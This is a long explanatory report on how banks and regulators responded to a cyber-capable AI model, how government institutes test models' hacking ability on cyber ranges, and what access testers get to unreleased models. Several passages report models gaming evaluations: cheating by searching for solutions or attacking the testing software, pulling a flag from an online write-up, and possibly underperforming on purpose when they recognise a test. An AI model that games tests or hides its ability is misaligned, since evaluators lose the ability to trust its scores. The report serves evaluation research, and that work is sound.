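Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, called the American meeting at short notice and held it at the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the officials could gather them quickly. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank that Anthropic had named as a Glasswing partner, could not come.

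The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so the Treasury may well have had advance warning. But no account of the meeting describes the evidence officials presented. AISI's test results came about a week later, so the only detailed public evidence at the time was Anthropic's own. One of Anthropic's examples was a browser attack in which a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the examples involved a financial institution's systems.

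The officials gave the bankers a spoken warning. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said the officials had gone through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

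A private meeting is fast, but this one left out smaller banks, which learned about it from the press later that week and had no document to work from. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* proposes a set procedure for such meetings.

In May the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems. The pause freed bank staff for urgent work, but examinations are also one way supervisors find out whether a bank can patch in time. By contrast, the president of Germany's regulator, Bafin, announced a new division that month for short, targeted technology inspections,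 according to Crisanto and colleagues.

The Fed itself still did not have Mythos on 15 July, 99 days after the meeting. That day Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that the Fed did not decide who had access and that he had been asking for a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got Mythos afterwards (*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026).

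Second-hand information can also go out of date. A letter to Bessent dated 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a prediction that other organisations would introduce models with similar abilities within 18 months, although Axios had reported in early May that OpenAI already had one.

### Britain's standing group and joint statement

Britain already had a suitable body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings public authorities and financial firms together to prepare for disruption. An executive director of the Bank of England and a managing director of UK Finance, the banking trade association, co-chair it. According to Crisanto and colleagues, its members include chief risk officers and chief operating officers. It aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four companies that run market infrastructure and two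 insurers. The Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, are also members.

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury spoke first, issuing a joint statement on 15 May, 38 days after the announcement. The statement was meant to clarify and reinforce their existing message, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*. They asked firms to act on governance, vulnerabilities, supplier risks, access and data protection, and recovery after an attack.

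British officials had better evidence than most, because a public institute in their own country had tested the model. They used stronger language than the Japanese did. *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks* (Jones, 2026) quotes them as writing that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were working faster and on a larger scale. A week later, the FSA cited AISI's work to point out that successful attacks on well-defended systems remained unproven. Both statements can be true, because a model can outperform a skilled person at particular tasks and still fail against a well-run bank. But an executive who read only the British statement would probably be more worried.

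CMORG's AI Taskforce published guidance and a webinar in June. The voluntary guidance covers governance, protection, fast response and cooperation between firms. The taskforce expected the time available to fix flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. An FCA review of several firms, published in September, found that the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond.

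### The Financial Stability Board and other countries

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from the G20 and other economies. On 18 May the Guardian reported that Anthropic would share its findings about cyber flaws with the board (cited in Crisanto and colleagues). Such a briefing could inform many countries at once, including those with no direct contact with Anthropic. It would have the same weakness as the company's briefings in Washington, because Anthropic would choose what to include.

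The FSB cannot give orders to banks, so its influence depends on what national authorities do with its advice. In a 2026 consultation report on how financial firms should adopt AI, it proposed that patching should keep pace as AI shortens the time attackers need. In August its chair wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Citing the letter, Crisanto and colleagues write that such risks can cross borders through links between financial firms and differences in countries' laws and cyber defences.

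Several other authorities acted in the spring and summer. South Africa's central bank wrote to the industry on 24 April, the day of Japan's first meeting, and an Australian regulator did so on 30 April. Hong Kong set up a task force of public and private experts. Singapore announced one with its banking association on 28 July, 112 days after Anthropic's announcement. In India, the chairman of the State Bank of India led a panel of banks.

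| Group | Members | Access to Mythos Preview at the time | Output | Days from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Fed meeting | Bessent, Powell and five bank chiefs | The Fed had none; the Treasury was still seeking it on 16 April | Spoken warning | 0 |
| Japan's first meeting | FSA, central bank, cybersecurity office, three megabanks, stock exchange | None for the government or the banks | Agreement to form a working group | 17 |
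| UK authorities | Bank of England, FCA, Treasury | AISI had tested it | Joint statement | 38 |
| Japan's working group | 36 bodies and the FSA | None for the government or the banks; some technology members belonged to Glasswing companies | Nine measures | 45 |
| CMORG's AI Taskforce | Part of a group of banks, insurers, market operators and public authorities | AISI had tested it | Voluntary guidance and a webinar | 55 to 84 |
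| Financial Stability Board | Financial authorities from many countries | Anthropic was to share its findings | Chair's letter to the G20 | 116 to 146 |

Officials in Washington acted fastest but put the least in writing. Japan took six weeks longer and produced instructions that a bank's technology department could follow, partly because it involved the suppliers who would have to do the work. Officials could have combined speed with written guidance by sending every bank a short notice after the first warning.

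### What the authorities agreed on

Crisanto and colleagues, who work on supervision at the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, surveyed the responses of authorities in ten national or regional jurisdictions and the European Union. They describe the approach that authorities were converging on as pragmatic. Supervisors kept their existing rules on cyber risk and told firms to apply them faster. They wanted boards to take charge, and firms to install patches sooner and prepare to recover from more successful attacks. They still expected less of small firms than of large ones.

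The authors also think that firms using autonomous AI agents themselves need some additional measures. Such a firm should know which agents it has, record what they do, limit their access to data and tools, require human approval for important actions and be able to stop them.

The authorities' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them probably relied on Anthropic's account and AISI's tests, and regulators using the same sources tend to give similar advice even if those sources are wrong. The survey also describes what authorities asked for but has little on what banks then did. The FCA's review is more informative on this point because it looked at firms, and its findings were less reassuring. The survey does not compare the authorities' access to the model, and the authorities it covers commented on the paper before publication.

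### What a task force can do without the model

A task force without access to an unreleased model can still help firms decide what to patch first. The FSA told firms to start with internet-facing systems that customers depend on, advice based on how important a service is rather than on what the model can do. A task force can also list whom to call at each bank, supplier and agency during an attack. It can run drills too, since organisers only have to assume a scenario, such as a hundred urgent patches arriving in one week or a payment system failing. Hong Kong's regulator encouraged banks to plan for AI-driven attacks in this way.

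Japan's measures show that much of the work on vulnerabilities could begin without Mythos, although CNBC's report on the Fed suggested that this was unclear. Firms could even search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, as the European Central Bank asked banks to do in May.

Judging Anthropic's claims was much harder because almost all the flaws were still secret. A finance ministry could ask AISI what the model had done in tests, but the answer would not cover a particular bank's systems.

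A task force also could not rank its members' systems by how exposed they were. Banks run a lot of software that no outsider has examined, and the only way to find out which parts contain flaws that Mythos Preview can exploit is to run the model, or one about as capable, on that software. Ranking systems by the importance of the services they support is a poor substitute, because an attacker may enter through a minor system and move from there to an important one. JPMorganChase could start testing with the model in April, while the Fed was still asking for access in July.

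US intelligence agencies learned more than any ministry could have from a public announcement, because they could try the model on their own systems. An official told the Associated Press that, during tests with Anthropic, Mythos had found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours.

### Whether acting on second-hand evidence was right

The case for acting early is that most of the advice would have been useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches now begin with attackers exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials. Older models were already dangerous when misused. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Ordinary precautions such as patching and dividing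 up networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved.

Waiting for access would also have kept the Fed silent for more than three months and delayed Japan by at least seven weeks. During that time, Glasswing's partners were finding thousands of serious flaws, each of which would eventually need a patch.

Critics could reply that the authorities amplified a company's warning about its own product. Some people have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to attract attention. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Financial Times count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count is weak evidence on whether the warnings were true, since a company with a more dangerous model would have more to warn about. A better objection is that finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. Large financial institutions disagreed about the danger. Some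 saw a possible threat to the whole system, and others saw a problem they could manage in the usual way.

Claims also became exaggerated as people repeated them. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that the model had found certain flaws in that time, which did not mean it could exploit them. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives both versions. A bank that had heard only Warner's version would have greatly overestimated what the tests found.

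Alarm can do particular harm in finance, where officials were trying to prevent a loss of confidence. Urgently summoning the heads of the largest banks could itself make customers nervous once the press found out, which it did within days. Rushed patching and postponed examinations also carry risks.

On balance, the authorities were right to act before they had the model, because most of the precautions were small burdens compared with a failure of the payment system. The case is weakest for cutting back tests of patches and pausing examinations, since both weakened existing safeguards in response to a threat that officials could not yet measure. The FSA handled the uncertainty best, because the document that told firms to hurry also told them that successful attacks on well-defended systems were still unproven.

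## How government testers measure a model's hacking ability

In the spring of 2026, tests by Britain's AISI were the main independent check on Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview for officials without access to the model. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have since given harder tasks to stronger models. A success rate from such a test means little without details of what the model attacked, how much computing it could use and how many times it tried.

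### Isolated challenges, cyber ranges and real software

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. CAISI drew its set from 285 difficult challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed.

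These challenges are cheap to run and easy to score. But each one tests a single skill, and the testers have in effect told the model that there is something to find. Models can also learn the answers to public challenges during training, or look them up. CAISI found that GPT-5 had fetched a flag from an online write-up of the challenge. To keep the answers out of training data, OpenAI built a test from serious flaws that had only recently become public, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

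A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a long attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Ranges test whether a model can use what it finds on one machine to reach the next, and whether it recovers from mistakes. Testers count the completed steps, so they can measure progress even when the attack fails. However, the builders of The Last Ones deliberately included a route through it, and a real network may not have one.

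Some tests use real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score depends on how many of 16 markers it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running its own code. The task resembles the problem defenders face just after a patch comes out, but it doesn't test whether the model could have found the flaw.

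Having a model search real software for unknown flaws tests whether its ability exists outside the laboratory. Campus Technology describes expert-led tests in which OpenAI's Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Such results are the best evidence of real-world ability, but they are hard to turn into a score. Nobody knows how many flaws the browser contains, so testers can't work out what share the model found.

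### From setup to score

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out each step. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and compared it with models including Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it reached through cloud services. For these three, it used versions without the outer filters that block dangerous requests, which requires the developers' cooperation. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The scores therefore measure what a model can do for somebody who has got past the filters, which is more than an ordinary customer would see.

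A language model only produces text. To let it act, testers connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. CAISI used a simple program of this kind from Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

Testers also have to decide when to stop, usually by setting a limit on tokens, the short units of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each flag challenge, giving full weight to what the model wrote and less to what it read. For each ExploitBench task, it allowed 300 messages. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens for its harder challenges and 100 million for an attack on a range. The institutes count tokens differently, so their limits are not directly comparable.

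A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI ran each recent model about five times on its challenges and ten times on The Last Ones. It has also published a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is steady (AISI).

The average then needs a margin of error. On CAISI's flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, each with a margin of nearly three points, so the gap between them could be chance. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7% and margins of about one point, so which model is better at hacking depends on the task.

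CAISI also combines its tests into a single scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI rescales the ability estimates so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it ten times in eleven. CAISI can then compare models that took different tests, but a single ability score doesn't show the kind of difference that separated GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview.

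Finally, testers have to read the record of what the model did, because a model can reach the flag by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts to cheat by every model examined, including searches for solutions online and attacks on the testing software. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing a score. Outsiders can check a result on a public benchmark by rerunning it, but they can't rerun tests on AISI's private ranges or the NSA's classified benchmark.

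### AISI's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview

In AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues, who also used a later AISI report, give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network in The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

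The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The test ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

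Within weeks AISI received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but AISI also found stronger results elsewhere. A developer can keep improving a model after testers have finished, so the results of a test before release apply only to the version tested.

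### Results up to December 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in one of ten. Moonshot planned to let anybody download Kimi K3, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

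The same assessment shows why testers use more than one measure. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best US models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. So it could sometimes work its way through a weak network but was much worse at writing the most serious kind of exploit.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately built-in route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly in July, failed every time.

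| Model | Cyber range | Full takeovers | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December |
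| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December |

A fault in the testing infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts only about one time in 20.

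The result partly answers the question AISI left open in April, because Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones. It still had no security team watching, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI had also disabled the safeguards in the public version. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice seems right, because a criminal could get round the safeguards or wait for an open model of similar ability without them.

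Other tests on real systems have produced similar results. Irregular, a security company that works with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

### What a low success rate means

Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

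| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, an attacker who uses it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A defender who reads that the model "fails nine times out of ten" could easily underestimate the risk.

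The formula can also mislead because real attempts are seldom independent. Imagine a model that always breaks into networks with a certain weakness and never breaks into others. If one network in ten has the weakness, the model's average success rate is 10%, but all 50 attempts on a network without it would fail. A security team that notices the first failed attempt may also block the second. Dependence can also help an attacker, who can save what the model learned in a failed attempt and start the next one from a better position.

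Testers also cannot measure p precisely from ten attempts. After one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20, so ten failures do not prove that the rate is zero.

Each attempt also has to be long enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An attacker who split 100 million tokens into ten short attempts would probably fail every time, but might succeed by spending them all on one long attempt.

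### The price of an attack

The number of attacks someone can attempt depends on the price. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At cloud prices in July 2026, that many tokens cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth as much, and cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek could cost as little as $50 to $100.

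Two models with equal scores can pose very different threats if one costs much less per attempt. The average cost of one success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, at a cost of roughly $17,000 to $33,000 per success. GPT-5.5 had the same success rate, but each success cost only about $3,300 to $6,700.

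A cheaper model can also give an attacker a better chance of success than a more capable one, because the same budget buys more attempts. For $10,000, an attacker gets one or two attempts with Mythos Preview, and two attempts at a 30% success rate give a 51% chance of at least one takeover. The same money buys at least 100 attempts with the cheapest models, which would give a 63% chance if the attempts were independent and each succeeded 1% of the time. The 1% is an assumption. A test with ten attempts would usually miss a rate that low, and if the true rate is zero, extra attempts don't help.

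The bulletin's estimates may be too high. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though these were isolated challenges with earlier models, and many runs probably ended before the limit. But by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had successfully attacked Zero Energy, a well-protected simulated network. Thesis9 estimates that the model's quickest successful run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50 in computing, a hundredth of the bulletin's lowest figure for Mythos Preview.

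Defenders can buy the same models, but Aldasoro and colleagues note that they have more to pay for because they must protect every system all the time.

### Why a test can understate what a model can do

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability. If they do it badly, their results depend more on their test setup than on what the model can do.

The token limit is the best-documented example. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens available raised success rates on its hacking challenges by about the same amount. A model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from ten million to 50 million. A regulator who saw only the results from a lower limit could wrongly judge a model to be below a danger threshold.

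Small token budgets also make progress look slower. AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so a low limit hides part of the difference between them and older ones. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

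Tests can also become too easy. The longest of AISI's isolated tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the small budget. These tasks therefore cannot measure how much more the model can do.

A model's score also depends on its prompts and tools. CAISI found that some models scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. For long hacking tasks, AISI added a tool that condenses earlier work so that the model can keep track of it. Attackers will look for such improvements, and they have more time to find them than testers facing a release date.

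Safety precautions can make it harder to elicit a model's full hacking ability. AISI used to give some agents internet access because real attackers have it. After the Mythos 5 incident that it reported in August, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The precautions were necessary, but an agent with restricted access may score lower than a real attacker's agent would.

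A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, saw signs of this in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Hiding the test is difficult. In April, an agent in a closed AISI test environment identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its operators.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most when it scores low or behaves well, because a model that treats a test differently from real use might refuse more often, follow rules more carefully or hold back its ability. However, it cannot fake a takeover of Zero Energy unless it cheats and the testers miss it. Successful attacks are therefore good evidence of ability even if the model knows it is being tested, but failures need more checking.

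### Why a simulation can overstate it

Most of the published ranges don't penalise a model for actions that defenders would notice. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how AI attackers perform when AI agents defend the network. The attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of cases in ordinary ranges, depending on the scenario and model, but in only 0 to 55% when the defenders were added.

In a simulated military scenario with 15 machines, an AI defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all of them. In a simulated company network, it tripled the time before the first break-in and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A model's score on an undefended network can therefore greatly overstate the threat to a defended one. Because the defenders were AI agents in a simulation, a hospital can't use these figures to predict how well its own staff would do.

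*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on another set of simulated networks, found large differences between runs of the same model. Models could alter their attacks to get past defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with the long sequence of steps after a break-in.

When AISI's engineers used AI agents to search a copy of the institute's own research platform for weaknesses, one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity (AISI). An organisation that relies on such a system may miss the warning signs of an attack and so be almost as exposed as the undefended range.

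A score from a test without defenders is therefore most useful as a warning about weakly protected networks. A bank with a good security team would learn more from knowing how long an attack ran before somebody noticed it and how far it had gone by then.

### What tests of defence measure

A model that is good at finding flaws can help defenders. Testers would want to know how many real flaws it found, how many it missed, how many of its alarms were false and whether its patches worked. To measure missed flaws, they need software whose flaws they already know. To check a patch, they can repeat the original attack and then run the program's normal tests to see whether the patch broke anything else.

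*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public organisations used frontier models to search their published code for flaws. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker bypass a login, obtain data or run code remotely. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anybody had exploited one.

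The price per finding does not include the cost of staff. Models flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and some findings turned out to be false alarms or flaws that other protections already covered. One team had a series of agents challenge each other's conclusions before a person checked every line. Another used the model to investigate results from traditional scanning tools. The case study does not report how many of the 407 findings were critical or how many candidates the teams rejected, so readers cannot work out how much expert time each useful discovery took.

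The centre concluded that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if people organise the work properly, which suggests that defenders do not need to wait for the very best model. It also found that a discovery still had to go through each department's normal process for reviewing and installing patches, which was designed for human speed.

Repair seems to have sped up elsewhere. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. These fixes reached a finished product, but their number does not show how many serious flaws remain.

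### Why an attack score does not measure exposure

AISI's attacks on The Last Ones begin with the intruder inside the network. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of these attacks, and that an attacker can get into one bank's network in 1% of campaigns and another's in 20%. The chance of a full takeover is 0.6% for the first bank and 12% for the second, although the model and its score are the same. Even these figures assume that both networks are as easy to cross as AISI's range, and they would be lower for harder networks.

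For a utility, the damage also depends on what the attacker can reach. An attacker who takes over a water company's office computers may stop the billing but not the water, unless the office network connects to the pumps. Mythos Preview took over Cooling Tower three times, which shows that it could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated industrial network. Those results don't show whether a particular water company's connections are safe, how quickly its staff would notice an intruder, or whether they could run the plant by hand.

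Answering those questions means examining the organisation's own systems, because a model's score on a simulated network cannot reveal the flaws in them. In the British exercise, for example, one of the critical flaws was in old automation attached to the code of an important government service, and it would have let an outsider run commands there.

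## What access testing institutes get to unreleased models

A testing institute can measure only the version of a model that the developer provides, and only for as long as the developer allows. CAISI and AISI get access through voluntary agreements. Both have announced which companies they work with but have said much less about what their testers receive.

### The agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made the first US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The American and British institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share access to them. In late 2024 they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI.

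Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated the two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. NIST says staff from other agencies may take part in the tests. These staff also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

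Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. NIST describes CAISI's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations, so experts from other agencies may do most of the classified work.

NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations includes tests done after release as well as before, and NIST does not say how many models the count covers.

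The announcement does not say how long testers get with a model, whether they can look inside it, who decides what they may publish, or whether a company that has signed can hold back a particular model.

AISI described its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 and signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. Its partnership with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards dates from 5 May 2026, the day of CAISI's announcement.

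### What access consists of

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With "black-box" access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers. They learn more if the developer also switches off the filters, supplies copies from several points in training, or provides a version without safety training. They also benefit from seeing the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. If the model fails to write an exploit, its reasoning may show whether it was unable to or decided not to.

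Testers who don't get a version of the model with reduced safeguards have to guess whether it could have done a task it refused. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. If the model refuses often, that limit may be far too high to be useful.

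Black-box testing is also slow at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times will miss it with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. "Grey-box" access offers a shortcut. A language model writes one token at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the developer shares these probabilities, the tester can multiply them along the answer:

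P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

This gives the 1 in 10,000 figure without any sampling. The method works for short answers that the tester can write down in advance. A cyberattack can succeed through many different sequences of commands, so testers still have to run the test repeatedly.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so testers can better estimate the most the model could do for an attacker who stole it.

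"White-box" access lets testers read and change the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, which may reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming. It also gives them a better chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave and that ordinary prompts would almost never set off.

Information from the developer helps testers choose tests and interpret the results. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can explain why the model refused a task. A list of the hazardous topics in the training data suggests what to test for. Testers can also compare their results with the developer's own. If the outside testers' score is much lower, their setup may be at fault. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was some help, but the statement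 alone did not give METR enough information to check the claim.

In one to three weeks, testers mostly rely on existing tests and find obvious problems. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat runs that failed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. The American framework allows up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, so it meets that standard only if the developer hands over the model at the very start.

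Charnock and colleagues leave out of their scale whether an institute is free to publish its results. That freedom matters a great deal to everyone outside the institute. A water company, for example, gains nothing from a thorough test if the results stay secret.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the standards in the EU code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

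| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, several versions, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weak safeguards |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the model's full ability, and of how its safeguards stand up to a determined attack |
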